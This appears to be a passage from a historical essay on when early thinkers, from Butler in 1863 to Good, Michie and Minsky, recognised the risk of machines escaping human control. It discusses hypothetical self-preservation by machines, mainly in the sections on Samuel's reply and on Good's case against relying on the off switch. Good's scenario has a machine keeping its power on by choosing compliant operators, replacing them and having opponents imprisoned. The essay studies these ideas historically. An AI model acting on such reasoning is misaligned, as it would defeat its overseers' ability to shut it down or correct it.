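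The date of recognition depends on which group is meant. In 1965 a panel of President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers discussed carbon dioxide at length in a report. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences published the Charney report, in which a group under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 3 °C, give or take 1.5 °C. The foreword warned that a wait-and-see policy might mean waiting until it was too late, which is the opposite of Polanyi's advice. Climate researchers had already been taking the question seriously for some time. Thomas Peterson, William Connolley and John Fleck (2008) reviewed papers from 1965 to 1979 and counted 44 that pointed to warming and 7 that pointed to cooling. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988 and signed a climate treaty in 1992.

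People usually cite the consensus studies to show that individual scientists accepted that human activity was causing warming. Naomi Oreskes (2004) read 928 abstracts from 1993 to 2003 and found none that rejected this view. Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman (2009) surveyed earth scientists, and 75 of the 77 respondents who were active climate researchers thought human activity was a significant cause. John Cook and colleagues (2013) rated nearly 12,000 abstracts from 1991 to 2011. About two-thirds took no position, and about 97 per cent of the rest endorsed human-caused warming. All three studies began because people were disputing whether scientists agreed. They show that agreement existed by the 1990s and 2000s but not when it formed, so it would be a mistake to treat 2004 as the year climate scientists became convinced.

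The same history gives these delays:

| From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhenius's calculation (1896) | his own acceptance of the conditional claim (1896) | 0 |
| Mauna Loa measurements (about 1960) | US presidential panel (1965) | about 5 |
| Callendar's paper (1938) | US presidential panel (1965) | 27 |
| Callendar's paper (1938) | Charney report (1979) | 41 |
| Arrhenius's calculation (1896) | US presidential panel (1965) | 69 |
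| Arrhenius's calculation (1896) | Charney report (1979) | 83 |
| Arrhenius's calculation (1896) | climate treaty (1992) | 96 |

Estimates of a delay can range from 5 to 96 years even when everyone agrees on the facts. The 55 years between Good's lecture and *Superintelligence* look ordinary beside the 83 years from Arrhenius to the Charney report, but long beside the 41 from Callendar to the same report. The comparison with Arrhenius seems fairer, because he and Good both made conditional claims with very little evidence about timing, whereas Callendar had at least tried to measure something.

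Climate change is only one case, and an unusually favourable one. Climate researchers could measure carbon dioxide every month at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, but nobody in 1960 could measure how close machines were to escaping control. People also choose climate change for this kind of comparison because the warnings turned out to be right. A fair baseline would include warnings that scientists ignored and that proved wrong, which are much harder to find.

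## Early warnings, from Butler in 1863 to Wiener in 1960

Before anyone could warn that machines might wipe out humanity, people had to believe that humanity could be wiped out, and for most of recorded history educated people didn't believe this. They told stories about the end of the world, but in those stories the end had a meaning, and something of value survived in heaven, among the gods or in a new creation. Moynihan (2020), in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, contrasts these stories with the modern idea that the species could disappear for good while the universe carries on aimlessly without it. He thinks this idea is only a few centuries old.

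### Why people found extinction hard to believe in

The main obstacle, Moynihan argues in *Existential risk and human extinction* (2020), was the principle of plenitude, which holds that no real possibility stays unrealised for ever. If a flood drowned every human being, humans would still be possible, so by this principle they would sooner or later return. In Plato, cataclysms wipe out earlier humanities as part of an endless cycle. Lucretius wrote of humankind perishing, but thought time eventually makes good every loss. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, people found the same comfort in other planets, which they assumed had humanlike inhabitants, so the loss of one world didn't seem to matter much.

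Evidence gradually weakened this confidence. In the 1770s Baron d'Holbach wrote that if the earth were destroyed, our species would go with it and not come back. By 1800 the French naturalist Georges Cuvier had identified 23 extinct species. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), a plague kills off humanity and the rest of nature carries on. In 1844 the Russian writer Vladimir Odoevsky imagined people bringing about their own extinction after using up their resources.

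Moynihan's claim that the idea of human extinction "could not" have existed until a few centuries ago seems too strong. His own timeline shows that around 1300 theologians such as William of Ockham were already imagining a world with no human minds in it, though they were sure that God would never make one. They could conceive of human extinction but had no reason to think it might happen. The main obstacle was therefore a lack of evidence, and geologists had supplied a good deal of that by 1800.

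People can fear machines without having a concept of extinction, because losing control of machines would resemble conquest by a foreign army, which people in antiquity understood well. But fossils suggested that one kind of creature can dominate the earth and then permanently give way to another, and Samuel Butler applied this idea to machines.

### Butler's letter of 1863

Butler was an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist. He had recently read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* when The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* on 13 June 1863, signed "Cellarius". Butler argues that machines had developed far faster than any animal or plant, from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day. He says usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for living things,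 because people keep and improve the designs that serve them and drop the rest. Clocks may one day be replaced by watches and go extinct, like the great prehistoric reptiles. Engineers were also giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and Butler expected this to become for machines what intellect is for us. He concludes that people are creating their own successors and will end up as the machines' domestic animals. He proposes destroying every machine at once, and adds that if this is impossible, it proves our servitude has already begun.

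Butler has versions of two of the four premises, that machines will surpass people and that people will be unable to correct the situation. He lacks the other two, that machines' goals may differ from ours and that surviving and gaining resources help achieve most goals. He assumes almost the opposite, since his machines feel no ambition or avarice and enjoy "the contentment of a spirit that knows no wants". He expects them to treat us kindly because they will need us to feed, repair and build them. People fail to correct the situation only because they have come to rely on machines too heavily to destroy them, so the machines don't need to resist.

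The evolutionary analogy is also weaker than it looks. If people keep the machines that serve them best, machines should become more useful to them, as sheepdogs did through breeding. Butler gets round this by counting the time people spend tending machines as slavery, but by that measure farmers are slaves to wheat. He had a better answer by 1872, when he developed the idea in his novel *Erewhon*. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, he now feared that machines would live off people like parasites, by appealing to their material wants at the expense of their deeper interests. A market could then breed machines that are bad for their owners, even though every owner chose freely. This is a serious argument about gradual loss of control, but it differs from the four-premise argument.

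It is hard to tell how much of this Butler believed. Commentators disagree about whether he meant to support or criticise Darwin, and in another letter to the same newspaper in 1865, he described machines as extra limbs of the human body, not a rival species. The 1863 letter shows that someone could draw the conclusion by then, but it is poor evidence that Butler accepted it.

Others had related ideas at about the same time. In 1860 the American botanist Asa Gray illustrated natural selection by supposing that boats could breed. George Eliot, in a chapter published in 1879, imagined machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves until they replace us, and Butler thought she had taken the idea from *Erewhon*.

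Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, probably came closest to the missing premise in a talk he gave to a Cambridge discussion society in about 1867. He described an imaginary machine in which a band links any two wheels that turn together and tightens each time they do so again, so that the machine learns by association. *Babbage Meets Darwin* quotes his suggestion that, if the machine could make others like itself with slight accidental differences, those that could "supply themselves most easily with fuel" would tend to last longest. Marshall had therefore seen that machines might come to pursue resources without being instructed to, through selection over many generations. Bostrom's later argument applies even to a single machine, if it can work out what its goal requires. Scholars didn't publish Marshall's talk until 1994, so it had no effect on the later discussion. It also illustrates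 the Signor-Lipps effect, since there could easily have been similar talks of which no copy survives.

### Robots, automata and Turing's broadcast

*TASRA* (2023), a classification of the risks that AI poses to society, lists the Czech writer Karel Čapek alongside Butler as one of the first to recognise the danger. In Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), a factory makes artificial workers called robots, who revolt and kill every human being but one. They then find that they can't make more robots, because one of the human characters has burned the formula. Butler had expected this kind of dependence on humans to keep machines friendly. Čapek's robots ignore it because they are angry, which they became after one of the factory's scientists made some of them more like people. The play therefore gives no reason to expect trouble from a machine without human feelings.

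The play came at a receptive moment. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a 2026 essay sceptical of fears that technology will destroy civilisation, finds no popular dread of this kind until just after the First World War, when it suddenly appeared everywhere. But people's fear of robots seems to have been mostly about work. In recollections published by FEE, an American free-market group, a speaker remembers that the word "robot" frightened Americans during a national debate about unemployment.

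In the late 1940s John von Neumann removed a real theoretical obstacle. Common sense suggests that a machine can only build something simpler than itself, as a lathe makes screws and not lathes. If so, every generation of machines would be worse than the last, and there could be no runaway improvement. In a lecture in Pasadena in 1948, and in more detail at the University of Illinois in 1949, von Neumann explained how to avoid this. His design has three parts:

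- a constructor, which builds whatever a coded description tells it to build;
- a copier, which duplicates any description;
- a controller, which runs the constructor, then runs the copier, and attaches the new description to the new machine.

If this machine is given a description of itself, it will build a complete copy with the description attached, and the copy can do the same. If the description also includes a further device, such as an extra arm, the machine's offspring will have the arm and pass it on. Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain threshold of complexity can only build simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complex as themselves or more so.

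Butler had written that the reproductive organs of machines were hardly conceivable, but von Neumann had now worked out how a machine could reproduce. He hadn't shown that a machine could *design* a better machine, because the description of the extra arm has to come from an engineer or a lucky copying error. Good's intelligence explosion, set out in 1959, requires a machine that can write the new description itself. Von Neumann also didn't present any of this as a danger.

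Alan Turing did predict a loss of control, in his 1951 talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He gave it on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme on which a panel discussed each week's talk. The talk argues against the common view that nobody can make a machine that thinks. Near the end, he supposes that such machines exist and considers what would follow. He thinks they would soon outstrip us, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concludes that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*.

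This supports the premise that machines may surpass people by giving a mechanism, whereas Butler had only projected a trend. But Turing doesn't say what the machines would do with control, or why they would take it. He also didn't treat the prospect as urgent. *Mocking AI Panic*, an essay critical of modern alarm about AI, quotes him as saying that it was "remote but not astronomically remote" and would almost certainly come within the next millennium, if it came at all. The panel included two mathematicians who had worked with Turing during the war. Michael Polanyi, who thought that scientists had been right to neglect his own theory of gases, was a regular member. Although the listeners were unusually well qualified, no research on the problem followed.

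### Wiener's argument in *Science*

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He lectured on the dangers of automation to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1959, and *Science* published a version on 6 May 1960. Wiener (1960) begins *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* by arguing against the assumption that a machine can produce only what people put into it. People had inferred from this assumption that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing, and had dismissed Butler on that basis.

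His counterexample is a program that plays checkers (draughts). A simple game-playing program scores each possible move using fixed weights for things like the number of pieces and their mobility. A learning program also uses its past games to change the weights to those that would have best fitted the wins. According to Wiener, after 10 to 20 hours such programs could clearly outplay their programmer, with tactics that the programmer might well not have foreseen.

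Even if people can understand anything a machine does, he argues, this doesn't help if understanding it takes them longer than the machine needs to finish. This can happen with a machine that is faster than its operators but no more intelligent. Similarly, a driver who understands how a car works will still hit a wall if he gets the information too late to stop.

Speed is dangerous when a machine isn't doing what people want, and Wiener thinks this will often happen because a machine carries out its given purpose literally. In a W. W. Jacobs story he cites, a man wishes on a magic monkey's paw for £200, and his son dies in a factory accident for which the company pays £200 in compensation. Wiener's industrial example is an automatic bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he discovers that he should have stopped it six months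 earlier. He also argues that a machine that decides when to launch missiles would have to learn from war games, because nobody has enough experience of nuclear war to train it on. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win under those rules even as the country is destroyed.

Together, these steps mean that correction may come too late. Wiener compares the operators to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who fall over because they can't feel where their limbs are. Likewise, the operators may have a working off switch but "not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He therefore says that before we start a machine we can't interrupt in time, we should check that "the purpose put into the machine" is what we actually want.

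Wiener's argument is much better than Butler's or Turing's because it gives a reason to expect that a machine's goals may differ from ours, and the reason doesn't depend on the machine having feelings. It also explains how people could fail to correct the machine, but in his account they fail because they are slow and badly informed. His bottle factory does nothing to hide the unsold bottles or to stop the owner from shutting it down. He comes closest to describing a machine that resists in a passage on slavery, where he says that complete obedience and complete intelligence don't go together and that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. But the Greeks had purposes of their own before they were enslaved, and Wiener doesn't say where a machine would get a reason to dominate anyone.

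Wiener had made the argument about purposes before the article. Pessimists Archive, which collects old press coverage of new technologies, describes a piece he drafted for *The New York Times* in 1949. In it he warned that machines would do what we ask and not what we ought to ask, and he already used the example of a factory that ruins its owner by following orders too literally. The editor rejected two drafts, then asked for the first one back so that he could combine them, but Wiener declined.

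Wiener thought the danger of giving machines too much authority was close, but he was much less worried about machines far more capable than people. In 1960 he wrote that military automata that don't learn were probably already in use, and that learning machines might well follow. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, he said that machines were certainly not learning more than people then, and would not "for a long time, if ever". He still saw a real danger of machines getting the upper hand, but he blamed intellectual laziness, because people who worshipped gadgets would hand decisions over to them.

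Wiener ends the article with an observation that bears on the delay. He says that fifty years of scientific development are like a day in a person's life, so an individual scientist sees only a small part of where the work is leading. Scientists may believe that their work serves good ends, but they can check this only partly, and only by a difficult effort of imagination.

### Samuel's refutation

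Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the checkers program that Wiener had in mind, published a refutation in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its central argument. "A machine is not a genie", Samuel writes, and it has no will. He argues that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by following the programmer's rules. To believe otherwise, he says, is to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

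Samuel denies the premise that a machine's goals may differ from ours. But Wiener's claim was that a machine may follow its instructions exactly and still do something terrible, because the instructions weren't what people meant. Samuel's would have been a good reply if Wiener had claimed that machines develop desires of their own. The genies and talismans in Wiener's stories are dangerous because they take wishes literally. When Samuel says that a machine's intentions are the programmer's "as specified in advance", he concedes that the specification determines what the machine does.

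Samuel may have conceded still more with "subsidiary intentions". Suppose a programmer tells a machine to make bottles, and the machine can work out that it will make none once somebody cuts the power. Keeping the power on would then be a subsidiary intention, derived by rules from the programmer's own, and the machine would need neither magic nor a will to form it. Nothing in his account of machines rules out instrumental convergence, in which quite different goals would lead to the same subsidiary intention.

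His program makes a better test of the dispute than either man's rhetoric. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reports that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours to play better than the person who wrote its program. It looks a few moves ahead and scores each position it could reach with a weighted sum,

$$S = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n,$$

where each $f$ measures a feature of the position and each $w$ sets how much that feature counts. It assumes that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for it. Samuel supplied a list of features, but the program had to find out for itself which ones mattered, how much, and whether they were good or bad.

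He fixed one feature himself, the advantage in pieces, and in effect called it one of the instructions that define the machine's task. If he had reversed its sign, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, where the aim is to lose one's pieces. Learning, he added, could only have made it better and better at giving them away. The same learning ability can thus serve either of two opposite goals, which is a simple example of the orthogonality thesis. One wrong sign would also produce a machine that grows steadily more skilful at the wrong task.

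Samuel also ran into a mild version of the problem that Wiener described, because he wanted his program to win reasonably soon but its scoring rewarded a win equally however long it took. Two kings against one is nearly always a winning position, so once the program had stored enough of these positions, every move seemed to lead to a win and it had no basis for choosing the quickest. Several early attempts at learning failed because of this. Samuel's remedy was to reduce the size of each score slightly for every move of delay. To use illustrative numbers, if a win is worth 100 and each move takes off 1, a win in three moves scores 97 and a win in nine scores 91, so the program chooses the quicker win. A loss in three moves scores −97 and a loss in nine scores −91, so when the program is losing, it delays the loss.

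The program supports Wiener's view of goals and foresight, but Samuel's view of how dangerous the machines of 1960 were. It could only choose moves on a board with 32 playing squares, and Samuel had listed everything it could take into account. It was probably also weaker than people came to believe. *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints a defeated master's claim that the machine played a perfect ending, and disputes most of what he wrote. Wiener remarked in the 1964 interview that the program beat Samuel only until Samuel learned a little more about checkers. Even so, Wiener uses the program in *God and Golem, Inc* (1964) to ask whether a creator can play a real contest against his own creature, and risk losing it.

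Samuel returned to the dispute two decades later, when P. R. Masani, the editor of Wiener's collected works, asked him to comment on an earlier paper. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, accuses the later Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and says his fears had proved largely unjustified. This is reasonable evidence against any prediction of disaster by 1981, but it is hardly evidence against the conditional claim, since nobody had yet built machines far more capable than people.

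Samuel had changed his mind about what computers could do, however. In drafts from the same week, he says that people could now confidently expect computers to take over many tasks that Wiener had thought beyond them, and that Wiener would have been even more afraid if he had foreseen the new chips. Samuel still rejected the idea that a machine could have purposes of its own. He quotes with approval Wiener's view of 1952 that the dangers of machines were "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". But a badly specified purpose is one of our own shortcomings, so Wiener could have said the same in 1960 without withdrawing anything. The two men seem to have disagreed less about how machines work than about whether a danger that comes from human error is a reason to worry about the machine.

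### What was available by 1960

By May 1960, readers of *Science* could find a sound case for a modest version of the conditional claim, that a fast machine with a badly chosen purpose may do irreversible harm before anyone stops it. Wiener had worked out most of this case by 1949, so its availability date is probably in the late 1940s. Samuel's reply is evidence that at least one leading researcher thought the case needed an answer. But one reply is not enough to date the field's recognition of the problem, and Samuel was in an unusual position because Wiener had used his program as the example.

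The main thing missing from these warnings was a general argument that most goals give a machine reason to survive and acquire resources. Without it, the problem looks like ordinary engineering. The owner of the bottle factory can install better gauges, run the line more slowly or check the stock every week, and a government can refuse to let a machine launch missiles. These precautions work if the machine does nothing to defeat them, but they are much less useful if it can do its task better by passing every inspection until nobody can switch it off.

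Wiener and the others didn't make one very short calculation. Suppose a machine has some chance $p$ of reaching its goal while it is running and no chance once it is off. If nothing else depends on the choice, it does better by staying on whenever $p$ is above zero, whatever its goal is. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had published all the theory this needs by 1944, and von Neumann described machines that build machines in 1948, but he doesn't seem to have connected the two. Turing came close in another BBC talk of 1951. He mentioned that people might keep thinking machines in their place by turning off the power at the right moments, but didn't ask whether the machines would have a reason to prevent it. Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, from a 1942 story, include a separate law that a robot must protect its own existence, as if engineers would have to add self-preservation deliberately.

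The programs of the day may even have misled people by suggesting that opposite goals call for opposite means. In checkers the obvious resource is pieces, which a program should keep if it plays to win and lose if it plays give-away. But more computing time and memory would help either program, because it could look further ahead and play better. Samuel's paper discusses at length how scarce time and memory were, but his program could only move pieces. It had no way to get more machine time, so there was no occasion to ask whether it would take some.

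Whether the stronger argument was available by 1960 therefore depends on how much imagination one expects of a competent researcher. The mathematics would have taken an afternoon. It was harder to picture a machine that could represent its own off switch and act on it, when no existing program represented much beyond a board or a set of formulas. If an argument counts as available when a researcher could have reached it in a few months using the ideas of the day, this one arguably was, and it is a little surprising that nobody has found it in print from those years. Someone who expects researchers to reason mainly from the machines they have would choose a later date.

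The case for urgency was much weaker. Butler called the machines' supremacy a question of time but gave no date, Turing allowed up to a thousand years, and Wiener doubted that machines would ever learn more than people. Only Good's guess of about twenty years was short enough to suggest that anyone should start work.

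## What AI researchers said about the danger, 1959 to 1992

Good wrote about the subject repeatedly for more than twenty years. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) suspected that no artificial brain would be much use until it was near a "critical size". If so, the world would pass very quickly from having no good machines to having a great many excellent ones. He therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

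In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described the route in more detail. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much would then produce a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, and spending a little more would produce one with that of the baby Newton. People could educate this last machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978 and cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

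He did consider the machine's motives, but mainly as an obstacle to progress. A selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, so he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by getting larger. He also wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, under the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he expected the machines to meet at a summit and decide to merge. He cheerfully presented this as a possible route to world government, and didn't discuss what either country could do if it objected.

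### The argument for an intelligence explosion

The best-known version of the argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which Good drafted in April 1963 and revised in May 1964, and which writers cite as either 1965 or 1966. He cites a book review he had written in 1951 as an earlier source for the idea, which supports the reader who wanted to move its date back from 1959. The argument has five steps, although Good runs some of them together:

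1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. People designed the ultraintelligent machine, so it could design a machine better than itself.
5. The better machine could do the same, and so on, until machines have left human intelligence far behind.

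Gizmodo calls this "a simple and elegant proof", but the last step doesn't follow from the others. Each machine may be better than the one before by a smaller and smaller margin. Suppose the first redesign improves the machine by an amount $g$, and each later improvement is $r$ times the previous one. If $r$ is less than 1, the improvements add up to

$$g + gr + gr^2 + \dots = \frac{g}{1-r}.$$

If $r$ is one half, the total never exceeds $2g$, however many machines design successors, but if $r$ is 1 or more, it grows without limit. Good says an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his definition doesn't determine $r$. He had been more careful in 1962, when he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it unlikely. An editor of the 1962 book also added a note that some scientific problems might be so hard that even an excellent machine would make slow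 progress. These doubts don't remove the control problem, because machine intelligence could level off far above ours.

Good also answered B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought that anyone who could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost.

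None of this shows that the machine would be dangerous. Good raises the danger in a proviso when he writes that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. He finds it curious that people so seldom make this point outside science fiction. Yet in his conclusions, about 45 pages later, he repeats the claim about the last invention without the proviso.

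Good also tried to put a price on an ultraintelligent machine. The economist C. F. Carter had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, or one "megakeynes", although "the sign is uncertain". He used the figure to argue for spending money on building it. If success is worth a megakeynes, spending a thousandth of a keynes is worthwhile even at odds of a billion to one. But if the machine could also be worth minus a megakeynes, the same arithmetic supports spending on safety. Changing the outcome from bad to good would be worth two megakeynes, so making that change one part in a billion more likely would be worth two thousandths of a keynes. Good didn't draw this conclusion at the time.

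### Good's case against relying on the off switch

He came close to it five years later. Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, emphasised both the promise and the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine. In a passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* reprints, he argues that people should already be thinking about such a machine, even if it is unlikely to arrive soon, because its effects, for better or worse, would be so large. This argument supports the urgent claim without relying on a confident forecast. According to Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed decades of predictions about AI, Good now expected the machine in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than his best guess eight years before.

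Good then considered the suggestion that people should stand ready to cut the machine's power. He replied that the machine could recommend its own operators, picking older men who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs, and could recommend paying them well. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. He concluded that people must keep an eye on the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

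This argument is strong because the machine's owners would probably approve of every early step, and the machine wouldn't need to overpower anyone until people had already lost control of the switch. Better monitoring might have helped Wiener's operators, who noticed the problem too late to use their switch, but it would do little for Good's operators, because they don't object to what they can see.

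But Good doesn't say why the machine would try to keep running. The comparison with politicians suggests that only a machine with bad motives would behave like this. He needed only a small further inference to reach the premise about survival and resources, which also covers machines with harmless tasks.

His later remarks were less cautious. *AI Risk & Opportunity* records that in 1982 he said philosophers had not solved their problems in 2,500 years, so people might need to build the ultraintelligent machine first and ask it how to design an ethical one. This is a poor plan unless the first machine's motives are already good enough for it to answer honestly. It also reverses the order he wanted in 1970, when he hoped people would discuss safeguards before the machine arrived.

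### Whether anyone answered Good's call

In his 1970 paper, Good proposed an association to consider the dangers and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. Nobody seems to have founded such an association by then.

This was true even though people had read Good. In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz wrote, in words very close to Good's, that human survival may depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, or that the machine may take over and make the human race redundant. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes his conclusion that a merely intelligent person could hardly expect to predict what such a machine would do. Someone who believes this has little reason to join an association for making such predictions.

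The nearest thing to an answer was probably a meeting in June 1972 at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como, where ten men from machine intelligence research and related industries spent five days discussing the social implications of their work. In *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* (2023), Rosamund Powell reports that they thought it was "too early" to act. She considers this disingenuous and points out that their funding was under threat. But a researcher who is afraid for his grant may also sincerely believe that the danger is a long way off, and a survey by one of the participants suggests that many researchers did believe this.

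### Michie's survey

Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, wrote in *Nature* on 23 February 1973 that after 25 years of fitful growth the subject was evidently here to stay. His article, *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, also reported a survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field.

In one question, Michie asked about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. According to his summary, quoted in AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, about half of those who replied considered the risk "negligible", most of the others "substantial", and a few "overwhelming".

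If all 67 answered, around thirty thought the risk was at least substantial. This figure is rough because the summary gives no counts and covers only those who replied to the question. Even if Michie had drawn the 67 at random, a result of one half would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. The labels are also far apart, so we don't know whether someone who put the risk at 3 per cent would have picked "negligible" or "substantial".

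Michie also asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27 per cent of respondents expected this within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent after more than 50 years. AI Impacts says that almost all expected it to take more than 20 years, presumably because it reads the answer "20 years" differently. Grace (2015) wrote in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three-quarters of these forecasts had not yet been proved wrong. The 50-year limit of the middle group's forecast passed in 2022.

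The two sets of answers are consistent, because the word "ultimate" put no date on the takeover. A respondent could call the risk substantial and still expect fifty years of safety. Most respondents also thought that success would enhance human intellectual and cultural life. Many of them therefore seem to have given some weight to the conditional claim while rejecting the urgent one.

The survey is good evidence that a field can know about a concern without recognising it. By 1973 machine takeover was familiar enough to appear on a questionnaire, and about half of those who answered did not dismiss it. But nobody had to defend calling the risk negligible, and the researchers who called it substantial did not start a research programme. The answers may also overstate how much anyone cared, since ticking a box takes little effort.

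The survey also weakens one explanation of the silence, that many researchers were worried but each thought she was almost alone. If that were true, publishing the survey should have changed how they behaved, since any reader of *Nature* could now see that dozens of colleagues shared the worry. No one has found that it did. Either few people noticed that sentence of the article, or they had other reasons for leaving the problem alone.

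### Minsky's remarks, and the trouble with dating them

Marvin Minsky, who helped to found the AI laboratory at MIT, was aware of the danger and predicted much shorter timelines for AI. Muehlhauser quotes him as saying in 1961 that machines might surpass us in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and in 1967 that within a generation people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence.

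*The Mind of the Machine* quotes at length another statement from the same period, in which Minsky rejects the idea that machines might approach our intelligence and go no further. He says our activities and aspirations would change utterly, whether or not we could keep some sort of control of the machines, "assuming that we would want to". The Harvard Crimson (1968) quoted it that November and said he had made it two years earlier, which dates it to about 1966. So Minsky had seen the question of control by then, but he set it aside in a single clause.

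A more important remark has no such date. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* reports that Minsky once imagined a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. The program might take over all the earth's resources to build more powerful computers to help it find a proof. The example illustrates the premise that Good left out, which is that a machine can have a reason to take everything even when its task is harmless and has nothing to do with power.

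The date when Minsky said this matters a great deal to the history. If he said it in the 1960s, the premise was circulating in a leading laboratory decades before anyone argued for it in print, but if he said it around 2000, he was one of several people with the same idea. The textbook's 2003 edition shows only that he had said it by then. Establishing an earlier date would require a dated letter, a recording or a student's notes. A listener's recollection decades later would be much weaker evidence.

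A historian can also compare the remark with Minsky's published work. The best candidate for a match is his 1984 afterword to *True Names*, a novella by the mathematician Vernor Vinge. In it he warns that it is dangerous to tell a servant what we want and leave it to choose the means, and, like Wiener, he mentions the story of the monkey's paw. He thinks the greatest risk comes from programs that make themselves more and more powerful, because a small accident of design could then lead them to put their own goals ahead of ours.

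The afterword connects Wiener's badly chosen purpose with Good's self-improving machine, which makes it one of the better statements of the danger from the period. But in Minsky's account, the machine's goals override ours through an accident. He doesn't say that almost any goal would give a machine reason to take resources. The afterword therefore makes it more plausible that he could have made the Riemann remark in the 1980s, but it doesn't show that he did.

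Even a quotation printed at the time can be unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years, with incalculable powers soon afterwards. Muehlhauser found good reasons to doubt the quotation. Minsky denied it and wrote a long rebuttal, other researchers complained that the reporter had invented things, and the article gives Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

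Minsky's denial is also imperfect evidence. He later said he had agreed with John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI project, that an intelligent system would take four to 400 years. The earliest source Muehlhauser could find for Minsky saying this is from 1981, and McCarthy's own version in 1977 was five to 500 years. Remarks like these evidently change as people repeat them, so unless someone finds a document, the only safe date for the Riemann remark is "by 2003".

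### What researchers worried about instead

Researchers did discuss the harm that computers might do. Oliver Selfridge, whose chapter follows Good's in the 1962 book, called automation and unemployment one of the century's pressing problems. He argued that being unemployed is harder than most jobs, so society should pay for it accordingly. If the pay were high enough, he said, people would willingly give up half of it to have a job.

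The fear of dangerous machines was also familiar outside the laboratories. Burck (1964) opened *Will the computer outwit man?*, a feature in *Fortune*, with the ancient notion that man-made devices might overwhelm and even destroy man. Specialists tended to write about more immediate subjects. *Some Thoughts About the Social Implications of Accessible Computing*, an early paper on shared computers, describes how earlier technologies had made eavesdropping easier and workers' skills obsolete. It argues that a technology has its full influence only when a large part of the population can use it, and that computers were reaching that stage.

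Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, was the best-known critic from inside the field. In 1966 he described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning users' statements into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in the program and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that we should not give computers tasks that call for human judgement and compassion, even if they could do them. He also criticised his colleagues for working on military projects.

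Weizenbaum was afraid that people would hand their judgement over to machines that shouldn't be trusted with it. This fear resembles Wiener's complaint about gadget worshippers, and it doesn't depend on machines becoming very intelligent. Weizenbaum thought his colleagues greatly exaggerated how closely machines could resemble people, so he had little reason to consider a problem that arises only if machines become extremely capable.

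In the early 1980s a group of American computer scientists founded Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. It was the kind of organisation Good had asked for, but they founded it largely because they were worried about the role of computers in nuclear war. Missile-warning systems had already given false alarms, and the Reagan administration was planning defences that would rely on enormous programs nobody could fully test. So computer scientists were prepared to organise against a catastrophe that involved computers, though this one could happen with the machines they already had.

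### The Lighthill report and the AI winters

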